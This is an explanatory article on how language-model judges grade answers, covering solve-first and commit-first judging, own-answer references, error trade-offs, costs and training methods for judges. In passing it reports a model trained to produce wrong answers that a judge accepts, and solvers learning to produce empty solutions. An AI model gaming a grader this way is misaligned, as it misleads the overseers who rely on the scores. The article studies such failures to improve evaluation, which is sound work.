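The program accepts the response only if the answers match. If they are numbers or multiple-choice options, the program can make the comparison itself.

A weaker version hides only part of the response from the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), judges saw a model's reasoning on a multiple-choice question without its final letter, and had to give their own reasoning before assessing the model's. But the remaining text could still give the answer away, and the judges read the model's argument before writing their own.

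Commit-first judging seems to be rare in practice. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, examined the default judge prompts in eight widely used evaluation frameworks. None of the 24 set-ups that could have used the method did so. Nine had the judge work through the problem with the response already in view, and 13 supplied a reference answer. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators and so has an interest in finding faults, but the study lists the software versions and files so others can check the counts.

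### How the response influences the judge's solution

A language model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If that text includes a fluent but wrong derivation, the model becomes more likely to write the same steps. Telling the model to work independently leaves the derivation in its input, where it can still influence the solution.

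Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. The answer is 19, because the solutions are the integers from −14 to 4. GPT-4 got this right when it saw only the question. As a judge, it was told to solve the problem independently before comparing two responses, one of which gave 19 and the other 20. Its "own" solution repeated the incorrect response's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and it chose that response.

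A judge can also solve the same problem correctly when grading one response and incorrectly when grading another. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, two people each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Qwen2.5-72B worked this out while grading a self-contradictory response from Llama 3.1 8B. But when it graded a tidy response from GPT-4o that omitted the case where both people pick 2, it accepted the argument and its answer of 25/36.

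*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured this effect on school-level maths problems. The judge could solve about 93% of the problems for which it saw a wrong answer. If it had solved them independently and accepted only matching answers, it could have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers. It accepted 71.9% of them when the prompt told it to solve the problem with the answer in view, and 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was grading.

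The gap is probably smaller for ordinary responses, because these wrong answers came from a model that had learned to produce answers the judge would accept. Developers can still use the comparison to check how a judge grades. If it accepts wrong responses more often than it fails to solve the same questions, it can't be solving each question independently and accepting only responses that exactly match its own answer.

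### The MT-Bench comparison

Zheng and colleagues introduced the own-answer reference in 2023 after finding that GPT-4 often misgraded maths. GPT-4 compared answers from two early open models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, to ten maths questions. It judged each pair in both orders, giving 20 verdicts per judging prompt. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

| Prompt | Failures | Failure rate |
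|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Solve first, in the same prompt | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Own-answer reference, from a separate call | 3 of 20 | 15% |

Both solve-first methods clearly beat the plain prompt, but the sample is too small to rank the two. Even if all 20 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 15% to 52% for the single prompt and 5% to 36% for the own-answer reference. The actual uncertainty is larger because each question appears twice.

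The test was also more likely to show the benefits of solving first than the drawbacks. It counted incorrect answers that GPT-4 called correct, and the two models were poor at maths, so they probably produced few correct answers for GPT-4 to reject by mistake. The faulty triangle key, which GPT-4 also wrote, shows what can happen when GPT-4's own solution is wrong.

### Own-answer references with 11 judges

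Lin and colleagues tested the method on a much larger scale. Their basic prompt already told the judge to solve the question first, so the experiment compares solving in the same prompt with adding a solution from a separate call. It doesn't show the full benefit of solving first.

With an own-answer reference, the partial correlation between solving a question and judging it correctly rose by about 0.35 on average. These are the averages for the 11 judges:

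| Questions | Solving in the same prompt | Own-answer reference |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (multiple choice) | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MT-Bench writing (human preferences) | 0.28 | 0.79 |

The correlation rose most on the writing tasks, which depend on taste. It rose by less than 0.3 on the two sets with definite answers.

A higher correlation shows that the verdicts depend more on the judge's own answer, not that the judge has become more accurate. That dependence is almost bound to increase when the judge's answer becomes the reference. On MMLU Pro, the method improved judging only for models that solved more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets.

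The gain came mainly from catching wrong responses to questions the judge had solved. Scores on these responses rose from between 0.46 and 0.75 to between 0.78 and 0.97 out of 1. On questions the judge had failed, its grading got worse. Krumdick and colleagues found the same pattern when GPT-4o compared pairs of responses.

The stronger correlation does make it easier to choose a judge. When a judge bases its verdicts on its own answers, its solving score better predicts how well it will grade, so Lin and colleagues recommend using the method with models that solve problems well in the relevant subject.

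### When solving first pays off

Having the judge solve the problem first tends to reduce false accepts and increase false rejects. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a false reject. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of them the same colour, and the bags end up with the same contents if he picks either of those two, so the probability of matching contents is 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 while grading and rejected a correct response of 1/3.

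Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the judge's own answer is right. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and a direct judge, which does not work out its own answer, accepts 90% of the correct responses and 50% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70.

Now suppose the judge accepts a response only if it matches its own answer, as in the re-solving model. It accepts correct responses at a rate equal to its solving accuracy, *c*, and wrong ones at the shared-error rate. If that rate is 5%, its accuracy is

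0.5*c* + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.5*c* + 0.475.

This is higher than 0.70 when *c* is above 0.45, so the judge has to solve more than 45% of the questions for matching to be the better choice. The table shows the errors on 100 correct and 100 wrong responses:

| Judge | Correct responses rejected | Wrong responses accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 50 | 70% |
| Matching, solves 30% | 70 | 5 | 62.5% |
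| Matching, solves 45% | 55 | 5 | 70% |
| Matching, solves 80% | 20 | 5 | 87.5% |

At the break-even point, the two judges make the same number of errors, but the direct judge's errors are mostly accepting wrong responses, while the matching judge's are mostly rejecting correct ones.

The break-even point also changes with the mix of responses and the quality of the direct judge. Let *p* be the share of responses that are correct, *a* the share of correct responses that the direct judge accepts, *f* its false accept rate and *s* the shared-error rate. Matching is more accurate when

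*c* > *a* − ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*f* − *s*).

If 80% of the responses are correct, the break-even point in the example rises from 45% to 79%, because there are more correct responses for matching to wrongly reject. If half are correct but the direct judge accepts only 20% of wrong responses, the break-even point is 75%. If only 20% of responses are correct, matching is more accurate at any value of *c*, but only because rejecting nearly everything is accurate when most responses are wrong. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem, and its break-even point is *a* − *f* + *s* for any mix of correct and wrong responses.

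Here, *c* should be the judge's solving accuracy on questions where the response is correct. This is usually higher than its overall solving accuracy, because a question that one model solves is more likely to be easy for another. Using the overall figure therefore tends to make matching look worse than it is.

Whether to have the judge solve the problem first also depends on which errors do more harm. If a false accept does twice as much harm as a false reject, as it might in training, the break-even point in the original example drops from 45% to zero. But a judge with very low solving accuracy would reject almost everything, so it would be little use in practice.

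### A test on both sides of the break-even point

Gozel tested commit-first judging in a program that repeatedly selected the best code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight solutions per round for 12 rounds, or 96 in total. Half of each solution's score came from visible tests and half from the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. The two best solutions became the starting point for the next round. Gozel counted the solutions that scored at least 0.8 but failed hidden tests. The table shows both runs of each condition and how many times the judge solved the task itself in three separate attempts.

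| Task | Ordinary grading | Commit-first judging | Judge's own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging overlapping intervals | 90 and 93 of 96 | 0 and 0 of 96 | 1 of 3 correct |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 of 96 | 50 and 75 of 96 | 0 of 3 correct |

On the interval task, most solutions wrongly merged intervals that did not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The ordinary judge identified the line that caused this and praised it. With commit-first judging, the judge's recorded solution was correct and the problem disappeared. On the duration task, the recorded solution accepted badly formed inputs it should have rejected. The judge therefore favoured solutions with the same fault, and in one run the final solutions passed exactly the same share of hidden tests as the judge's own.

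Gozel concludes that a few attempts at solving a task can predict whether commit-first judging will be safe. The duration result supports this, but the interval result was partly luck. The judge solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so it could easily have committed to a wrong solution. It also used the same solution for all 96 candidates in a run, so one mistake could have ruined the run.

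Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did better on the interval task. It solved the task in all three attempts, and even with ordinary grading, only 4 of 96 solutions got a high score while failing the hidden tests. The evidence comes from four small programming tasks, though, and two of those produced no errors to detect because Sonnet 5 solved them from the start.

### Questions with several acceptable answers

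Matching a response against the judge's own answer works best when a question has one correct answer. If it has several, the judge can solve the question and still reject a correct response because it differs from the judge's answer.

Even good references can lead a judge to reject correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges that compared 624 answers with references accepted only 5 wrong answers but rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

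*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise concludes that a reference helps when it gives the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many acceptable answers. On one set of 500 pairs, adding a reference raised the judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. Part of this gain was mechanical, because correct answers repeated the reference. On 310 summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more correct sentences as errors, but the increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods.

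References can also make strong judges worse on a mixed set of tasks. *To Jev or Not to Jev* used RewardBench 2, which covers instruction-following and safety as well as factual and maths questions. With a reference written by GPT-5.6, the best decision model's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 81.8%, while the weakest model's rose from 57.3% to 68.5%. A developer with a mixed set could have the judge solve the problem first only when the question has a single answer.

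### Deciding question by question

A judge might solve 60% of a set overall but nearly all of its easy questions and few of its hard ones. It would be better to use its own answer only where that answer is likely to be right. Without an answer key, the developer can look at whether the judge gives the same answer repeatedly:

1. Ask the judge to solve the question several times in separate calls, with some randomness in its sampling and without showing it any response.
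2. Group equivalent answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2.
3. If enough of the answers agree, use the agreed answer as the reference.
4. If they don't, defer to another method, such as a direct judge, a stronger model or a person.

Before using this switch, the developer should run it on questions with known answers to see how often the agreed answers are right. If 10 of 100 agreed answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is still about 6% to 17%.

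Zhou and colleagues use a more gradual measure of disagreement. If a model gives *K* answers to a question and *pⱼ* is the share that give answer *j*, the score is

−Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ* / log *K*.

The disagreement score is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when they all differ. Eight answers split 7–1 score 0.18, while a 5–2–1 split scores 0.43. When the researchers measured difficulty by the disagreement among eight answers from Qwen2.5-3B, they found the same broad relationships between difficulty and judging as they had with the answer key. This supports using disagreement as a sign of difficulty, but doesn't show how often an agreed answer is right.

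Checking whether a judge's repeated answers agree cannot reveal a mistake that it makes every time. Suppose a judge answers each of 100 questions four times. It is always right on 60 of them and gives the same wrong answer every time on 15. On the other 25, each answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the wrong answers vary. A single answer is right 70% of the time, while an answer that appears all four times is right about 80% of the time. Taking more samples wouldn't raise this figure, because the judge would still give the same wrong answers to those 15 questions.

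How much the switch helps depends heavily on who grades the deferred questions. The direct judge in the break-even example has an accuracy of 70%. If half the responses are again correct and the shared-error rate is 5%, matching every response against a single answer from the judge gives an accuracy of 82.5%. Sending the questions without agreement to the direct judge raises this only to about 83%, while having a person grade them without error raises it to about 91%.

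There is some evidence that consistent mistakes are common, although the largest test compared different models rather than repeated answers from one model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined whether three language-model judges made the same errors as Jev, a decision model. Jev gave 92 wrong verdicts on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. The three judges repeated these wrong verdicts 55.8% of the time, compared with 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. In another group of 84 errors that Jev made with high confidence, the judges' median verdict matched Jev's wrong verdict in 82 cases.

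Repeated answers from one model probably share even more mistakes, because they come from the same training. In one small example, Gozel's interval task, only one of Claude Opus 4.8's three attempts was correct, and its answers contained variants of the same misunderstanding about which intervals touch. A majority vote could have chosen the wrong rule, while requiring all three attempts to agree would have deferred the task.

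Deferring can still work well when a better judge is available. *To Jev or Not to Jev* decided when to defer using a decision model's confidence instead of agreement among samples, and sent the least confident verdicts to Claude Opus 5.5. The decision models alone scored about 81% to 82% on JudgeBench, and sending 41% of the pairs to Opus raised accuracy to 91.5%. Opus alone scored 94.4% on the same pairs.

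### Judges that already reason

Many early comparisons used models that gave only a short explanation before their verdict. Reasoning models write out much more of their work, and they may solve the problem while grading even without being told to. *To Jev or Not to Jev* found that, with the same grading instructions, GPT-5.6 scored 84.4% on JudgeBench without reasoning and 93.1% with it. A reasoning model may therefore already provide some of the benefit of a solve-first prompt.

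Zhou and colleagues found a similar sign in two Qwen3 models with extended reasoning. These judges rejected wrong responses more reliably on easier problems, whereas judges without extended reasoning showed no consistent trend. This would make sense if the reasoning models were comparing responses with their own solutions, which are more often right on easy problems. But the reasoning models still had more trouble with wrong responses from strong models than with those from weaker ones.

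Telling the judge to solve the problem first may not fix that either. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, a prompt that required it to solve each maths problem before grading. It still missed more errors when the responses came from stronger models, and it still accepted fewer correct responses on harder problems.

A judge that reasons for longer still sees the response, so a persuasive mistake could still mislead it. Gozel's results with Claude Opus 4.8 suggest that fixing the judge's answer in advance can still make a 2026 model's grading much better or much worse. None of these tests compares a plain prompt with a solve-first prompt on the same reasoning model, so a developer would need to run that comparison to find out whether the extra instruction helps.

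### What it costs

Solving a problem usually takes more text than judging a response. Zhou and colleagues report that, on a set of maths problems, GPT-4o used an average of 482 tokens to solve a problem and 193 to judge a response. Adding a separate solution would therefore raise the output for one response from 193 tokens to 675, about 3.5 times as much.

The extra cost per response falls quickly when there are several responses to each question, because the judge can reuse its solution:

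| Method | 1 response | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | 193 | 1,544 | 3,088 |
| One solution, then judging | 675 | 2,026 | 3,570 |
| Five solutions, then judging | 2,603 | 3,954 | 5,498 |

These totals hold only if judging takes the same number of tokens with and without a reference. With 16 responses, one solution adds 16% to the output, and five solutions for an agreement check add 78%. Solving first therefore adds much less output per response when the judge ranks many candidate answers than when it grades one response to each question.

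A cheaper model can also compare responses with the reference. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, GPT-5.6 wrote one short reference per question and Jev compared 16 responses with it. This cost $0.0051 per question, versus $0.0827 when GPT-5.6 graded the responses itself with reasoning. On questions with a single answer, the cheaper method put a correct response first 90.8% of the time, versus 91.2% for GPT-5.6. The main risk of sharing a reference is that, if it is wrong, it can make the judge reject every correct response to that question.

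## Judges that misgrade problems they can solve, and training that helps

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, solved a math problem correctly but picked the wrong answer when it judged two responses to the same problem. The task was to find the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on *y* = *f*(*x*), given that (4, 7) lies on the graph of *y* = 3*f*(2*x*) + 1. Substituting gives 7 = 3*f*(8) + 1, so *f*(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. The first response reached 10 in this way. The second wrongly halved the *x*-coordinate, arrived at (2, 2) and answered 4. The model called the second response accurate, rejected (8, 2) as not following from the equation, and picked 4.

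Sun, Yu and colleagues give this example in *S2J* ("Solve-to-Judge"). A stronger model is one way to fix an error like this, but the judge could already work out the answer, so training it to use that ability when grading might be enough.

### An early test on trivia questions

*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) described the problem using models from 2023. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answered 905 trivia questions, then graded one another's answers and those of a weaker open model, Vicuna-13B. The researchers also marked every answer by hand. The judges had no reference answers, but each wrote its own marking guide before grading. They could also answer "partially correct" or "I don't know", and the accuracy figures exclude cases where either was the final grade.

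The next table separates the two kinds of error, based on the published counts. The last column covers other models' correct answers to questions the judge itself answered incorrectly.

| Judge | Questions solved | Correct answers accepted, solved | Wrong answers rejected, solved | Correct answers accepted, unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 79% | 80% | 78% (35 of 45) |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 86% | 32% | 73% (118 of 161) |
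| PaLM-2 | 66% | 91% | 16% | 89% (296 of 332) |

Oh and colleagues report that the judges were 80% to 90% accurate on solved questions, although these counts give 77% to 79%. The three judges were not equally good, despite their similar accuracy. PaLM-2 accepted 84% of the wrong answers to questions it had solved, so its accuracy came almost entirely from accepting nearly everything. GPT-4 made both kinds of error about equally often, and it failed to mark as correct about 8% of the correct answers it had written.

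GPT-4 and PaLM-2 accepted correct answers about as often whether or not they had solved the question, so they were not just comparing answers with their own. GPT-4 may have recognised some answers that it could not recall. But the study doesn't report how many wrong answers the judges accepted on unsolved questions, so leniency could also explain the high acceptance rates.

### Measuring the gap

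Sun and colleagues measured the solve-to-judge gap, the share of solved questions that a judge still misgrades, for 12 open models. They used pairs of one correct and one wrong response to questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA. They also tested how well each model judged when the prompt contained the correct answer. These are averages over the three sets for five of the models:

| Judge | Solving accuracy | Judging accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap | Judging accuracy, given the correct answer |
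|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3% | 60.0% | 37.3% | 82.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 30.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5% | 66.7% | 29.0% | 94.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 81.5% | 79.4% | 16.0% | 94.4% |
| RM-R1-32B | 80.8% | 81.6% | 13.9% | 96.5% |

The R1-Distill models learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and RM-R1-32B is the larger one with extra training as a judge. Across all 12 models, the gap ran from 13.9% to 37.3%, though the main text of *S2J* gives 14.9% to 35.2%. *S2J* also describes judging accuracy as converging on 95% once the judge has the correct answer. This roughly fits the 32B models, which scored 93% to 97%, but the 7B models scored only 83% to 92%.

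A coin flip would misjudge 50% of these pairs, so a gap of 37.3% is only 12.7 percentage points better than guessing. On GPQA, the gaps for Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were 44.5% and 47.2%, barely better than chance.

Lucky guesses explain part of those two figures. Qwen2.5-7B solved 32.0% of the GPQA questions, where guessing among four options gets 25%. If it knew the answer to 9.3% of them and guessed on the rest, about 71% of its "solved" questions were luck. It would presumably misjudge half of the lucky ones, so its gap on questions it could really solve would be about 31%, not 44.5%. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the same correction lowers the gap only from 33.7% to about 32%. MATH needs almost no correction because its answers are free text, and the gap there was also 33.7%. Luck makes GPQA look worse than the other two sets, but after correcting for it,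 this judge still misgraded about a third of the questions it could solve on all three.

The gap also needs a comparison with unsolved questions, because a judge can be equally poor on both. If *c* is solving accuracy, *j* judging accuracy and *g* the gap, judging accuracy on unsolved questions is

(*j* − *c*(1 − *g*)) / (1 − *c*).

On MATH, Qwen2.5-7B judged 66% of the pairs correctly on problems it had solved and 68% on problems it had not, calculated as (0.668 − 0.660 × 0.663) / 0.340. Being able to solve a problem therefore gave it no advantage in judging.

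Sun and colleagues attribute the gap to models solving problems less well when they are judging, which fits the earlier examples of judges copying mistakes from a response. But better solving would not fix every grading error. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which compares judges' scores for students' maths work with experts' scores, a judge sometimes named the student's key error and still gave too high a score.

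### Rewarding the solution as well as the verdict

*S2J* trains a judge by reinforcement learning. The judge makes several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely in future. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the procedure for each pair is:

1. The judge sees the question and both responses, writes its own solution, and then picks the better response. It does this 16 times.
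2. An attempt earns 0.5 if its solution is right and another 0.5 if its verdict is right.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt's total with the average of the 16 and adjusts the model accordingly.

For maths and factual questions, a program checks the solution against the answer key. Tasks such as creative writing have no key, so a separate reward model scores the judge's solution and the two responses. The solution earns its 0.5 if its score is closer to the better response's score than to the worse one's. For example, if the responses score 8 and 4, any solution that scores above 6 earns the reward. When the reward model scores the worse response higher, the researchers don't trust its scores for that pair, so only the verdict can earn a reward.

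Training used 20,000 pairs, and the gap fell on all three sets:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, MMLU-Pro | 33.7% | 18.7% |
| Gap, MATH | 33.7% | 12.1% |
| Gap, GPQA | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Gap, average | 37.3% | 21.1% |
| Judging accuracy, average of four benchmarks | 66.9% | 72.7% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of training because the two judges had different prompts. The trained judge had to solve the question first, while the untrained judge had a general prompt with instructions to begin by comparing the responses. Testing an untrained model with the solve-first prompt would have shown how much the prompt contributed on its own.

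Sun and colleagues trained versions with only one of the two rewards. PPE Correctness is a benchmark of response pairs with objectively right answers, and PPE Preference uses people's choices between chat responses.

| Reward | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 60.4% | 37.3% |
| Solution only | 53.4% | 52.5% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 62.7% | 30.4% |
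| Both | 65.5% | 64.3% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only the solution made judging worse on every measure and brought it close to chance. The reward did not depend on the verdict, so training did nothing to keep the verdict consistent with the solution. Judging got worse even though the judge sees both responses while it solves, and could earn the reward by working out which one is right and copying its answer. The result implies that a judge will not automatically use a solution it has just written, and needs a reward for the verdict to learn to do so.

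The two rewards work well together even though the formula gives no bonus for agreement between them. A correct solution followed by a wrong verdict earns 0.5, the same as a wrong solution followed by a verdict that is right by luck. The link between solving and grading probably forms because a judge most reliably earns both rewards by solving the problem correctly and then relying on its solution.

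### Training on solving alone

Training a model to solve problems outside the judging task doesn't reliably improve its judging either. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three small Qwen2.5 models on competition maths, rewarding either correct solutions or correct verdicts on the model's own solutions. They then had each model judge solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

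| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems had no effect on the smallest model's judging and made the middle one's worse. It helped the largest model almost as much as judge training did, so the pattern may not hold for bigger models. These results are also plain accuracies, so some of the differences could come from a change in how readily a model accepts solutions.

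The reverse effect was stronger. Models trained only on judging solved about as many problems as models trained only on solving. The 7B model averaged 38.4% after training on judging and 38.9% after training on solving. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. After 145 training steps on judging and 105 on solving, the model averaged 79.8% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 76.1% after 250 steps on solving alone. Training a judge can therefore change which questions it can solve, so a developer should measure its solving accuracy again afterwards.

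### Judges trained on their verdicts

Most trained judges that reason before giving a verdict are rewarded only for the verdict. The best known are probably the RM-R1 judges, which range in size from 7B to 32B (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026, *RM-R1*). The judge first classifies a question as reasoning or ordinary chat. It solves reasoning questions itself before comparing the responses, and for chat it writes a list of criteria. It receives +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and its solution doesn't affect the reward.

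Before this stage, the versions built on ordinary chat models also learn from about 8,700 example judgments written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3. The 32B judges averaged about 81% on three benchmarks, and GPT-4o averaged 78%.

Chen, Li and colleagues added the parts of their training method to Qwen2.5-32B one at a time. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a benchmark for judges, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 86.3% to 94.4%. Telling the judge to write criteria or solutions barely changed accuracy (94.2%), and having it sort the questions into two types raised it to 96.3%. Training on examples from stronger models then lowered it to 95.2%, although the average over all question types rose slightly. The researchers stress that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it produced most of the improvement on reasoning questions.

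It did less for the solve-to-judge gap. Sun and colleagues measured a gap of 31.2% for the RM-R1 judge built on Qwen2.5-7B, close to the 30.4% for their own verdict-only version. Both judges started from the same model and improved by only 6 to 7 points, compared with 16 when the solution also earned a reward. The similar results from two separately trained judges make the value of the extra reward more believable, though the team that proposed it made all the gap measurements.

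A judge can also learn to solve a problem before grading it without being rewarded for solving it. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models on 22,000 artificial pairs of responses, with rewards for correct verdicts and for being right whichever response came first. The judges learned to write their own reference answers and compare the responses with them. On JudgeBench, where random guessing scores 25%, the 8B judge improved from 32.3% to 42.0% and the 70B judge from 48.6% to 60.0%. In contrast, the judge in the more recent *ReSI-Math* (2026) earns its reward by predicting whether a solution is correct, and does not write its own.

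### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In pairwise grading, a reward for the correct verdict also rewards half of all guesses. A judge that picks the neater response and happens to be right gets the same reward as one that spots the error. Several methods from 2026 therefore check the judge's reasons too.

*R-Align* (2026) has a second model check whether the judge's explanation contains the same core reasoning as one from a trusted judge. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) has the judge list its reasons, scores the list against human reasons, and multiplies that score by 1 if the verdict is right or 0 if it is wrong. A correct verdict with none of the right reasons therefore earns 0, whereas *S2J* would still give it 0.5. But both methods need good reference reasons, which are hardest to get for questions that are hard to solve.

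Improving a judge's accuracy may not make it better for training other models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reasoned before their verdict with judges that gave only a verdict, on creative writing. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with the verdict-only judges wrote better stories, as rated by a larger judge.

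With 4B judges and a 4B writer, the writer's rating peaked at 961 with the verdict-only judge. With the reasoning judge, it peaked at 803, then fell to 501 as training continued. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not have caused the worse result. Stories have no correct answer, so this is weak evidence about maths or science, but it is still a good reason to test a judge in the training loop where it will be used.

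### Does training help on unsolved questions?

*S2J* reports each model's solving accuracy, judging accuracy and gap, so the formula given earlier also shows how training changed judging on questions the judge could not solve. RM-R1-7B and RRM-7B are both verdict-trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and RM-R1-32B comes from the 32B model. Each cell gives judging accuracy:

| Judge | MMLU-Pro, solved | MMLU-Pro, unsolved | GPQA, solved | GPQA, unsolved |
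|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72% | 50% | 53% | 36% |
| RM-R1-7B | 79% | 50% | 60% | 37% |
| RRM-7B | 75% | 56% | 61% | 46% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 83% | 60% | 76% | 42% |
| RM-R1-32B | 87% | 58% | 76% | 48% |

RM-R1-7B's grading improved by 7 points on the questions it could solve and hardly changed on the rest. Its solving accuracy also hardly changed, so it seems to have learned to use the same ability better. RRM-7B improved by 6 and 9 points on questions it couldn't solve, but each of its scores on those questions has a margin of error of about 7 points. It also solved fewer MMLU-Pro questions than the original model (55% compared with 61%), so its unsolved set there probably includes some easier questions.

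On GPQA, every judge scored below 50% on the questions it failed. This fits the re-solving model, which predicts 33% for four-option questions that the judge always gets wrong. Some judges may also have returned no verdict, which would lower their scores. Training a judge to rely more on its own solution could lower these scores further.

The *S2J* judge is harder to assess because the study reports its gap but not its solving accuracy. If it solved as many questions as before training, the smaller gap alone would raise its judging accuracy by an average of 8.7 points on the three sets. Its score on all of PPE Correctness, which includes two more sets, rose by 8.8 points. Better judging of solved questions could therefore explain the whole gain, with no improvement on unsolved ones.

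The way these methods train the model makes that plausible. If all 16 attempts at a question contain a wrong solution, they all earn zero reward for the solution. None scores above or below the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that reward. The verdict reward still varies between attempts, but if the judge is guessing, it mostly reinforces lucky guesses.

Developers also tend to remove the hardest questions from the training data. Chen, Wang and colleagues drop questions on which all of the model's answers are wrong, because they expect the model to learn little from them. Duo and colleagues leave out problems that the sampled models always or never solve. *Judging the Justification* (2026), which also supervises the judge's reasons, drops a question from one training stage if every readable judgment of it is wrong. Including such questions can also cause problems when one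 model learns to solve and judge at the same time. *$V_1$* (2026) warns that if the judge trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the solver may start to produce empty solutions.

Training might still help a judge grade problems it can't solve. The judge could learn to look for contradictions or test an answer by substitution, neither of which requires a full solution. To find out, a developer can record which questions the model fails before training, then measure its balanced accuracy in grading answers to those questions before and after. If the model also tries to solve them again after training, the developer can separate the questions it has learned to solve from those it has learned to grade without solving.

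## Grading correctly without being able to solve: answer keys, step checks and proof checkers

A judge does not always need to solve a problem to tell whether a response is right. A developer can give it the correct answer, ask it to check the reasoning in the response, or have a program decide instead. The choice determines what the judge still has to do and how it can go wrong.

### Answer keys

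With an answer key in the prompt, the judge only has to compare answers, and even fairly weak models can often do this. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, had three models grade answers to 100 questions from each of three sets, with the keys supplied. On trivia questions, Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on GPT-3.5's answers agreed almost perfectly with the human majority, with a kappa of 0.93. When it graded its own answers to TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions where a right answer can take many forms, kappa was only 0.74. The human markers also agreed with each other less often on that set.

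Small judges make mistakes even when the prompt includes the correct answer. Under this condition, Qwen3-14B accepted a tenth of the wrong solar-cell answers, and the weakest 7B judges in *S2J* misjudged about one pair in six.

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured how much an answer key helps stronger judges. GPT-3.5 answered 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, most worth one or two marks. Three people and five AI judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) each marked every response. The table compares the judges' marks with the human ones. Average error is the distance between the mean of the five judges' marks and the human mark, as a share of the marks available.

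| What the judges saw | Average error, all responses | Average error, fully correct responses | All five gave full marks, humans gave zero | All five gave zero, humans gave full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and response only | 12.7% | 7.9% | 13 | 9 |
| Official solution as well | 8.3% | 8.4% | 2 | 12 |

The solution helped the judges catch wrong responses but not recognise correct ones. Judging by the figures, the average error on responses that did not deserve full marks fell from about 19% to 8%. The error on fully correct responses rose very slightly.

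One problem was to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. GPT-3.5 counted the weight of the water but left out the air pressure, and gave about 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million. All five judges gave this answer full marks when they didn't have the solution. With an answer key, the error is obvious because the two numbers differ by a factor of nearly seven.

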